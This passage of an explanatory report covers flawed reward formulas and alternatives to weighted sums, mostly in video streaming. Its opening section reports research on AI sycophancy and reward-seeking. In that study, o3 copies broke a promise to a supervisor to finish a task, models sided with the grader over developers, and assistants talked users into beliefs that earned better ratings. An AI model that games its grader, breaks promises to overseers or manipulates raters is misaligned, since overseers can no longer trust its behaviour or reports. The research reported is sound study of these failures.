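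No real people took part, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harmful answers. The experiments therefore show that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are or how a company's full set of reward signals would affect the result.

### Siding with the grader

In many training runs, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers. The model may then learn to give whatever answers it predicts the grader will reward. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions.

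In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what a grader rewards from what company leaders want by changing what models believed about each. They trained copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run on invented documents, such as articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. For another, they described the reverse.

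The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The drop to 9 percent is more striking, because the late version had already broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents. The rate fell when the documents described a grader who wanted honesty, even though they also described leaders who wanted the task finished.

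Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, later versions sided with the grader over users and developers more often, although the increase was small or uncertain in some tests. How often they sided with users over developers changed much less, which suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders specifically. The run included no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 model OpenAI released.

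If a model of this kind is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty, a better reward formula would improve its behaviour in training but might not affect what it does when it believes that nobody is grading. The streaming agents are simpler. They respond to buffer levels and download speeds, and nothing suggests that they model the designer who wrote their reward.

### Where the comparison with streaming fails

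Designers of feeds and assistants, like those of the streaming system for the household with four screens, add several signals into one score, and that score can rise while the service gets worse. OpenAI's new signal upset the balance among existing signals, as a large weight on fairness did in streaming. In both cases, a separate measure of the harm would have helped reveal the problem.

Viewers who sit through twenty seconds of freezing still prefer a video that plays, and they can say so afterwards. But an assistant talks to the person who will rate it, so it can earn a better rating by changing that person's beliefs or wishes. For example, the simulated travellers whom the assistant talked out of booking no longer wanted to travel, so they had no reason to complain about a failed booking. Viewers also notice when a picture freezes, whereas *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*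 (2026) cites evidence that people are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens.

It is less clear how long such changes last. Participants in Cheng's experiments became more certain that they were right after a single conversation, but those in Naveed and Fain's study did not change their opinions more often with an agreeable assistant. The study in which most participants chose the sycophantic assistant also found that such assistants make dealing with other people feel less satisfying over time. If that is right, sycophantic assistants may change the standard by which users judge their friends' advice.

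This possibility complicates OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A later survey could identify users who regretted sending a message that Claude had written. It would probably miss users who still held a false belief they had adopted, because they might report that the assistant had helped them. To detect that harm, a company would have to check whether the belief was true, which it cannot learn from ratings.

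## Alternatives to a fixed weighted sum

The designer of a video player can set a limit on stalling instead of converting stalls into points and trading them against picture quality. Other options are to train several policies and let people choose among them, to replace the fairness index with a score that never favours making a viewer worse off, or to learn from people which sessions are better.

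### A limit with a moving weight

*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises one score while keeping others within limits. For example, a streaming operator might want the best picture quality that keeps stalling to an average of 0.02 seconds per segment. Most methods still use a weighted sum during training:

quality − λ × (stall time − 0.02)

Unlike a fixed weight, the weight λ, called a *multiplier*, changes as the agent learns. It rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the agent stays within it. The trained players in the household with four screens stalled for 0.21 seconds per segment. If each update adds ten times the excess over the limit, λ rises by 1.9 after one update and keeps rising until the penalty for stalling outweighs the reward for a sharper picture. The designer chooses only the limit. Facebook's engineers also used a stall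 limit, but only to choose among agents they had trained with fixed weights.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, used only constraints to teach a robot with six wheeled legs to stand up. The robot had to finish level and in the right pose, without falling, touching the floor with its body or swinging its legs too fast. The multipliers that weight these constraints started at zero and were adjusted automatically during training. In simulation, the robot reached the upright pose, while agents trained on each of five hand-written rewards did not. The policy also worked on the real robot. The five failures do not show that every reward formula would fail, and Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that they do.

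### The monitoring problem

Some tasks have no correct weights. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

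An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step solves this task. In the long run it spends a third of its time in each place, and no policy can spend more time at the base without neglecting a region.

Now suppose a designer gives the agent 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ points for each step in region 1 and λ₂ points for each step in region 2.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | Policy with the highest reward | Share of time at base, in region 1, in region 2 |
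|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Alternate between the base and region 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | Stay in region 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | Stay in region 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Every policy | Any possible shares |

Other weights fail in similar ways. If both are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions however it divides the rest. If either is above 1, the agent never returns to the base. The coin-tossing policy earns the highest reward only when both weights are exactly 1, but every other policy then earns the same reward, so maximizing the reward doesn't favor the coin-tossing policy.

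Adjusting the multipliers during training does not solve this problem by itself. The changes push the agent from one bad policy to another, and when the designer stops training, the result is whichever policy the agent has at that moment.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers after training and include them in the agent's state, alongside its location. During training, the agent learns the best behaviour for many combinations of multipliers. In use, a simple program adjusts the multipliers according to where the agent has spent its time.

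In one test, the program updated the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ every ten steps with a step size of 0.5. If the agent spends all ten steps in region 1, λ₁ falls by 0.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33 and λ₂ rises by 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17. After enough updates, the agent leaves region 1. The multipliers record how far the agent's time in each region falls short of the requirement. At any given moment the agent was following a policy that fails the task, but on average it spent a third of its time in region 1, as required.

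A conventional method, which retrains the agent as the multipliers change, took about 8,000 rounds after λ₁ passed 1 to change the agent's behaviour, whereas the agent that observed its multipliers switched in the same round. In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that their method meets every limit in the long run and comes close to the best achievable score. The proof assumes some policy can meet all the limits with room to spare. The four screens need 2.75 megabits per second even at their lowest bitrates, so on a slower link the multiplier for stalling could rise forever. The designer would need a separate rule for that case.

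A limit on a long-run average also permits very bad sessions. If the limit is an average stall of 0.02 seconds per segment, or 2 seconds per 100-segment session, an agent could meet it by stalling for 100 seconds in one session out of 50 and never in the others. A limit on the wrong quantity doesn't help either, since four frozen screens would satisfy a rule that F must be at least 0.95.

### Limiting the worst sessions

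*SafeSABR* addresses these rare, severe stalls on satellite links. Its agent first learns to imitate a planner that is given future connection speeds. It then trains with PPO on the linear QoE formula minus a penalty based on the average stalling in the worst tenth of sessions, so many good sessions can no longer mask a few terrible ones.

A separate program checks each bitrate before the player requests it. It uses a cautious forecast of the connection speed to work out whether the segment would arrive before the buffer runs low. Suppose the buffer holds 7 seconds of video, the program keeps 1 second in reserve, and the forecast is 30 megabits per second. The segment must then arrive within 6 seconds. A four-second segment at 60 megabits per second would take 8 seconds, so the program lowers the bitrate to 30 megabits per second, at which the segment would take 4 seconds.

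The table shows the effect of each part, with the cautious RobustMPC planner for comparison. Each video lasts just over three minutes.

| Version | QoE score | Average stalling (seconds) | Average stalling in the worst 5% of sessions (seconds) | Sessions with over 10 seconds of stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4,738 | 8.9 | 49.3 | 28.7% |
| Imitation and penalty | 4,684 | 4.7 | 30.1 | 17.3% |
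| Imitation and check | 4,658 | 3.2 | 29.7 | 9.7% |
| All three | 4,631 | 2.5 | 22.7 | 7.2% |
| RobustMPC | 4,568 | 1.7 | 16.3 | 3.8% |

Among these five versions, the higher the QoE score, the larger the share of sessions with severe stalls. A designer who looked only at the score would choose the version where severe stalls affect the most sessions.

The check did more to prevent severe stalls than the penalty did. The complete system changed only 4.3 percent of the agent's requests. In one difficult session, the check reduced stalling from 31.4 seconds to 2.9 seconds and raised the QoE score from 1,389 to 2,567.

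The penalty still has a fixed weight, and increasing that weight does not always help. Doubling it from 20 to 40, without the check, slightly lowered the share of severe sessions but raised stalling in the worst 5 percent from 30.1 to 34.8 seconds. *SafeSABR* also does not set a maximum share of severe sessions. That share was 7.2 percent overall, but 12 percent on the American recordings and zero on the German ones.

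### Choosing after training

An operator may not know which trade-off is acceptable before seeing what each one does to the video. *Multi-policy* methods therefore train a set of policies with different trade-offs and let the operator choose among them afterwards. Weil and colleagues propose this for streaming as an alternative to tuning α further.

A single agent can provide every trade-off in the set. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) builds on Envelope, which trains one neural network that takes the weights as an extra input. Training uses many randomly chosen weights, so an operator can later enter new ones and get different behaviour without retraining. Unless the agent can randomise, the set still lacks any compromise that no choice of weights produces.

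A smaller set of policies can be better than a larger one. In a simulation of wildlife conservation, PCN, an existing method, produced about 20 policies on average, while the best method from Siddique and colleagues produced about 15. The smaller set scored about 60 percent higher on hypervolume, a measure of how much of the range of good trade-offs a set covers.

The choice also depends on which measurements people see. The trained players from the household with four screens average 0.69 on QoE and 0.96 on F, and the hand-written rule Greedy-8 averages 0.85 on each. Neither is better on both, so an operator who saw only these averages would have to choose without knowing that the trained players freeze for about 21 seconds per session and Greedy-8 for about one.

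Watching sample sessions would make this difference obvious, but viewers could miss rare problems. If 7.2 percent of sessions stall severely, someone who watches ten random sessions has a 47 percent chance of seeing no severe stalls. People therefore also need figures for the worst sessions.

Who makes the choice also matters. An employee of a streaming company would probably choose for millions of households, some of which would prefer a different balance. Each household could choose for itself, but its members may disagree, and whoever controls the settings could favour their own screen.

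### A welfare function that cannot favour levelling down

Siddique and colleagues also replace the weighted sum itself. They use the *generalised Gini welfare function*, which sorts people's scores from lowest to highest and gives the most weight to the lowest:

W = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y₁ is the lowest score and yₙ the highest. The weights are all positive, add up to 1 and get smaller from w₁ to wₙ.

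With two viewers and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, scores of 1.0 and 0.8 give a W of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.86, while scores of 0.65 and 0.55 give only 0.58. The streaming reward with α at 0.25 gave both outcomes 0.825. Two frozen screens have a W of 0, the lowest possible value.

Levelling down, in which the better-served viewer loses quality and the other gains nothing, always lowers W. If the first viewer still has the higher score, W falls by 0.3 times the loss. If the first viewer drops below the other, W also falls, because the lowest score is now lower and the highest is no higher. This holds for any positive weights.

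W still rises when a better-off viewer gives up some quality to a worse-off one. If the viewer at 1.0 gives up 0.05 and the viewer at 0.8 gains 0.05, W rises from 0.86 to 0.88.

The streaming reward has almost the same form for two viewers. If x is the lower score and y the higher one, the players' average reward is

(1 − α) + (1 − α/2)x + (3α/2 − 1)y

At α = 0.25, the formula becomes 0.75 + 0.875x − 0.625y. The higher score, y, has a negative weight, so levelling down increases the total. When α is above 2/3, both weights are positive, and the formula ranks outcomes as a generalised Gini function does.

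Because W depends on who is worst off, an agent needs to know what each user has already received. Siddique and colleagues give an example with two users, in which W gives a weight of 0.8 to the worse-off user and 0.2 to the other. The first user already has 10 points and the second has none. The agent can give 10 points to the second user or 5 to each. If W counts only the new points, it is 5 for the equal split and 2 for giving everything to the second user. If W also includes the earlier points, the equal split produces totals of 15 and 5 and a W of 7, while giving everything to the second user produces totals of 10 and 10 and a W of 10. Siddique and colleagues therefore add the points each user has received so far to the agent's state.

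They tested three versions of their method in three simulations: protecting two endangered species, gathering resources on a grid, and advertising seven products. In all three, their methods scored higher on welfare, which they were trained for, than three existing multi-policy methods. The "users" were species, resources and products. In the resource simulation, the version that could act at random had less equal results than the other versions but the highest welfare, because it collected more overall. A reward based on F might have penalised that result.

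*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same function to an agent that has already finished training. The method leaves the agent's policy unchanged and trains a second network, QFair, mostly on recordings of what the agent does. QFair estimates how much each action would improve welfare, given what each user has received so far. The method then multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by a factor that grows with this estimate, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a video player would choose a high bitrate with probability 0.6 and a low one with probability 0.4, and the factors are 1 and 3, the probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3.

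In several simulated domains, this method substantially improved welfare while the agents kept a competitive total reward. An operator could use it to change a fairness goal without retraining. In the household with four screens, however, each player would need to know how the other three viewers were doing, and the players Weil and colleagues trained do not receive this information.

A designer who uses a generalised Gini function must also choose its weights and the period the scores cover. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a gain of 1 point for the worse-served viewer outweighs a loss of up to 2.3 points for the other. Siddique and colleagues apply the function to each user's average return. If a coin toss decides every evening which of two viewers gets a perfect picture and which gets none, both average 0.5 and W is 0.5, which is higher than if both had a steady 0.45. If W were calculated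 separately for each evening, it would average only 0.3 for the coin toss, less than the steady 0.45.

### Training on which session is better

A generalised Gini function still needs a QoE score for each viewer, and an agent can exploit faults in that score. In *Tiyuntsong*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2018) trained Pensieve for about seven days with its default settings. The agent fetched the lowest bitrate until its buffer was large enough, then switched to the highest. It kept a high QoE score, but the researchers considered this strategy a trick that broke the basic rules of good streaming. Pensieve's designers had presented a similar jump, made under a formula that favours high definition, as good planning. The QoE score alone is not enough to decide between these views, because the answer depends on how much viewers mind a poor picture at the start.

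Tiyuntsong avoids a weighted score by training two agents that compete on the same connection. A written rule determines which agent streamed the video better, and each agent's reward depends only on whether it won or lost.

Its successor, Zwei, compares sessions by a single agent. In *Self-play Reinforcement Learning for Video Transmission*, Huang, Zhang and Sun (2020) have the agent stream the same video over the same recorded connection 16 times, making somewhat different choices each time. In every pair of sessions, the one with less stalling wins, and if the two stalled for about equally long, the one with the higher bitrate usually wins. PPO then makes the choices in winning sessions more likely. Because the rule never combines bitrate and stalling into a single score, a higher bitrate cannot make up for clearly longer stalling.

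With 4K video, Zwei's average bitrate was 10 percent higher and its stalling 57 percent lower, apparently compared with Pensieve. Zwei also had the highest Elo rating, a chess measure based on wins and losses, but that comparison favoured Zwei because it used the same rule Zwei had trained on. The bitrate and stalling figures are better evidence, although they do not favour Zwei on every connection. On one connection recorded on a ferry, Zwei's bitrate was about 4.5 percent higher than Pensieve's, but it stalled for 7.1 seconds while Pensieve did not stall.

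The rule is easy to understand, but an agent can exploit whatever it leaves out. Zwei's rule does not count changes in bitrate, so a video that keeps switching between sharp and blurred ranks the same as a steady one with the same average bitrate. In a shared household, a rule that covered only one screen would let a player win by making the other screens freeze.

### Learning the score from viewers

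A score learned from viewers' ratings can replace the fixed weighted sum. Huang and colleagues developed Jade, which learns a QoE score from 43,200 ratings that 32 viewers gave to 1,350 video sessions. In training, Jade compares two sessions rated by the same viewer and learns to give the one that viewer preferred a higher score. It never compares ratings from different viewers, so it avoids the problem of people using rating scales differently.

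Researchers trained a linear formula and a neural network, then measured how often each ranked two sessions in the same order as the viewer did.

| Score | Pairs ranked as the viewer ranked them |
|---|---|
| Pensieve's formula | 61.3% |
| Jade's linear formula | 67.3% |
| Average rating by all viewers | 72.2% |
| Jade's neural network | 75.5% |

Even the viewers' average rating disagrees with an individual viewer's rating in more than a quarter of the pairs, so part of the error in any shared score comes from real differences between people.

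The neural network was the most accurate on recorded sessions but riskier to use as a reward. For very poor pictures, its score sometimes wrongly rose as stalling increased. A planner that maximised this score spent 11.5 percent of the time stalled, almost twice as much as the same planner with the linear formula. A reinforcement learning agent trained only on the network's score stalled 4.1 percent of the time without getting a better picture.

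A learned score can fail like this because it is only as reliable as the viewer ratings it was trained on. Where viewers have rated few similar sessions, the network may not lower the score for a longer stall. During training, an agent tries many unusual combinations of quality and stalling and repeats those that score well, even if the score is wrong.

Jade relies mainly on the linear formula early in training, while the agent's choices are still close to random. It gives the neural network more weight as the agent becomes more certain of its choices. The finished agent beat existing algorithms by 8 to 38 percent on the network's score and held stalling to an acceptable level. But the other agents had learned poor policies from this same score, and no viewers rated the new sessions.

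Microsoft ran a much stronger test with video calls. In *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for Microsoft Teams that estimates every 60 milliseconds how much data a connection can carry. The picture freezes and speech becomes garbled if the estimate is too high, while an estimate that is too low makes the picture worse than it needs to be.

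People rated the sound and picture of test recordings, and two large models learned to predict their ratings. These models were too slow for live calls and needed the original sound or video, so the researchers trained smaller ones to reproduce their scores from statistics such as freezes, resolution and lost data. The agent's reward combines the two smaller models' scores:

α × audio quality + (1 − α) × video quality

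The agent learned from records of about a million real calls that had used Microsoft's existing method. It never experimented on live calls, and training favoured recorded actions that had led to better scores, so it had little chance to find strange behaviour that the models would score incorrectly.

For two weeks, Microsoft assigned more than 25 million calls at random to the new agent or the existing method.

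| Measure | Existing method | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted audio quality, out of 5 | 4.4701 | 4.4702 |
| Predicted video quality, out of 5 | 4.1700 | 4.1721 |
| Share of rated calls that users called poor | 1.80% | 1.60% |

The last row is the best evidence in this section that a learned reward can improve people's experience, because it comes from users' opinions of their own calls. The share of poor calls fell by 11 percent, although the predicted scores hardly moved. An average over all calls may barely change when only the few bad ones improve.

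That share includes only calls that users chose to rate, and the evidence is not overwhelming (p = 0.02). Khairy and colleagues also still use a weighted sum. Ratings of separate sound and video recordings do not measure how much picture quality a caller would give up for clearer speech, so a designer has to choose α in some other way.

### Matching the method to the fault

The right alternative depends on what is wrong with the reward.

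| Fault | Example | Methods that can help | What they still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | A second of stalling costs too little | Constraints with moving multipliers, or a choice among many policies | A sensible limit, or good information for whoever chooses |
| Wrong form of trade-off | Enough fairness makes up for a frozen screen | Constraints with multipliers in the state, or a rule that puts stalling before bitrate | A complete list of what matters, and a period over which to judge it |
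| Wrong measure | F is 1 when every screen is frozen | A generalised Gini function in place of F, or a QoE score learned from people | Ratings of the kinds of session that the trained agent produces |

The example of the household with four screens has more than one of these faults, so it would probably need more than one method. For example, a designer could learn the QoE score from ratings, combine the four viewers' scores with a generalised Gini function, and limit stalling for each viewer in each session. None of the experiments above tested such a combination.

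Poor training was also part of the problem in that household, and a better objective would not fix it. Adjusting the multipliers during training can make learning harder, because the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. Ishihara and colleagues adapted their training algorithm for this reason.

*SafeSABR* checks each request and blocks any bitrate that the buffer cannot support, so it can help whether the agent chose that bitrate because of a bad reward or bad training. On a shared link, the check would need to forecast each player's share of the capacity, which depends on what the other players request.
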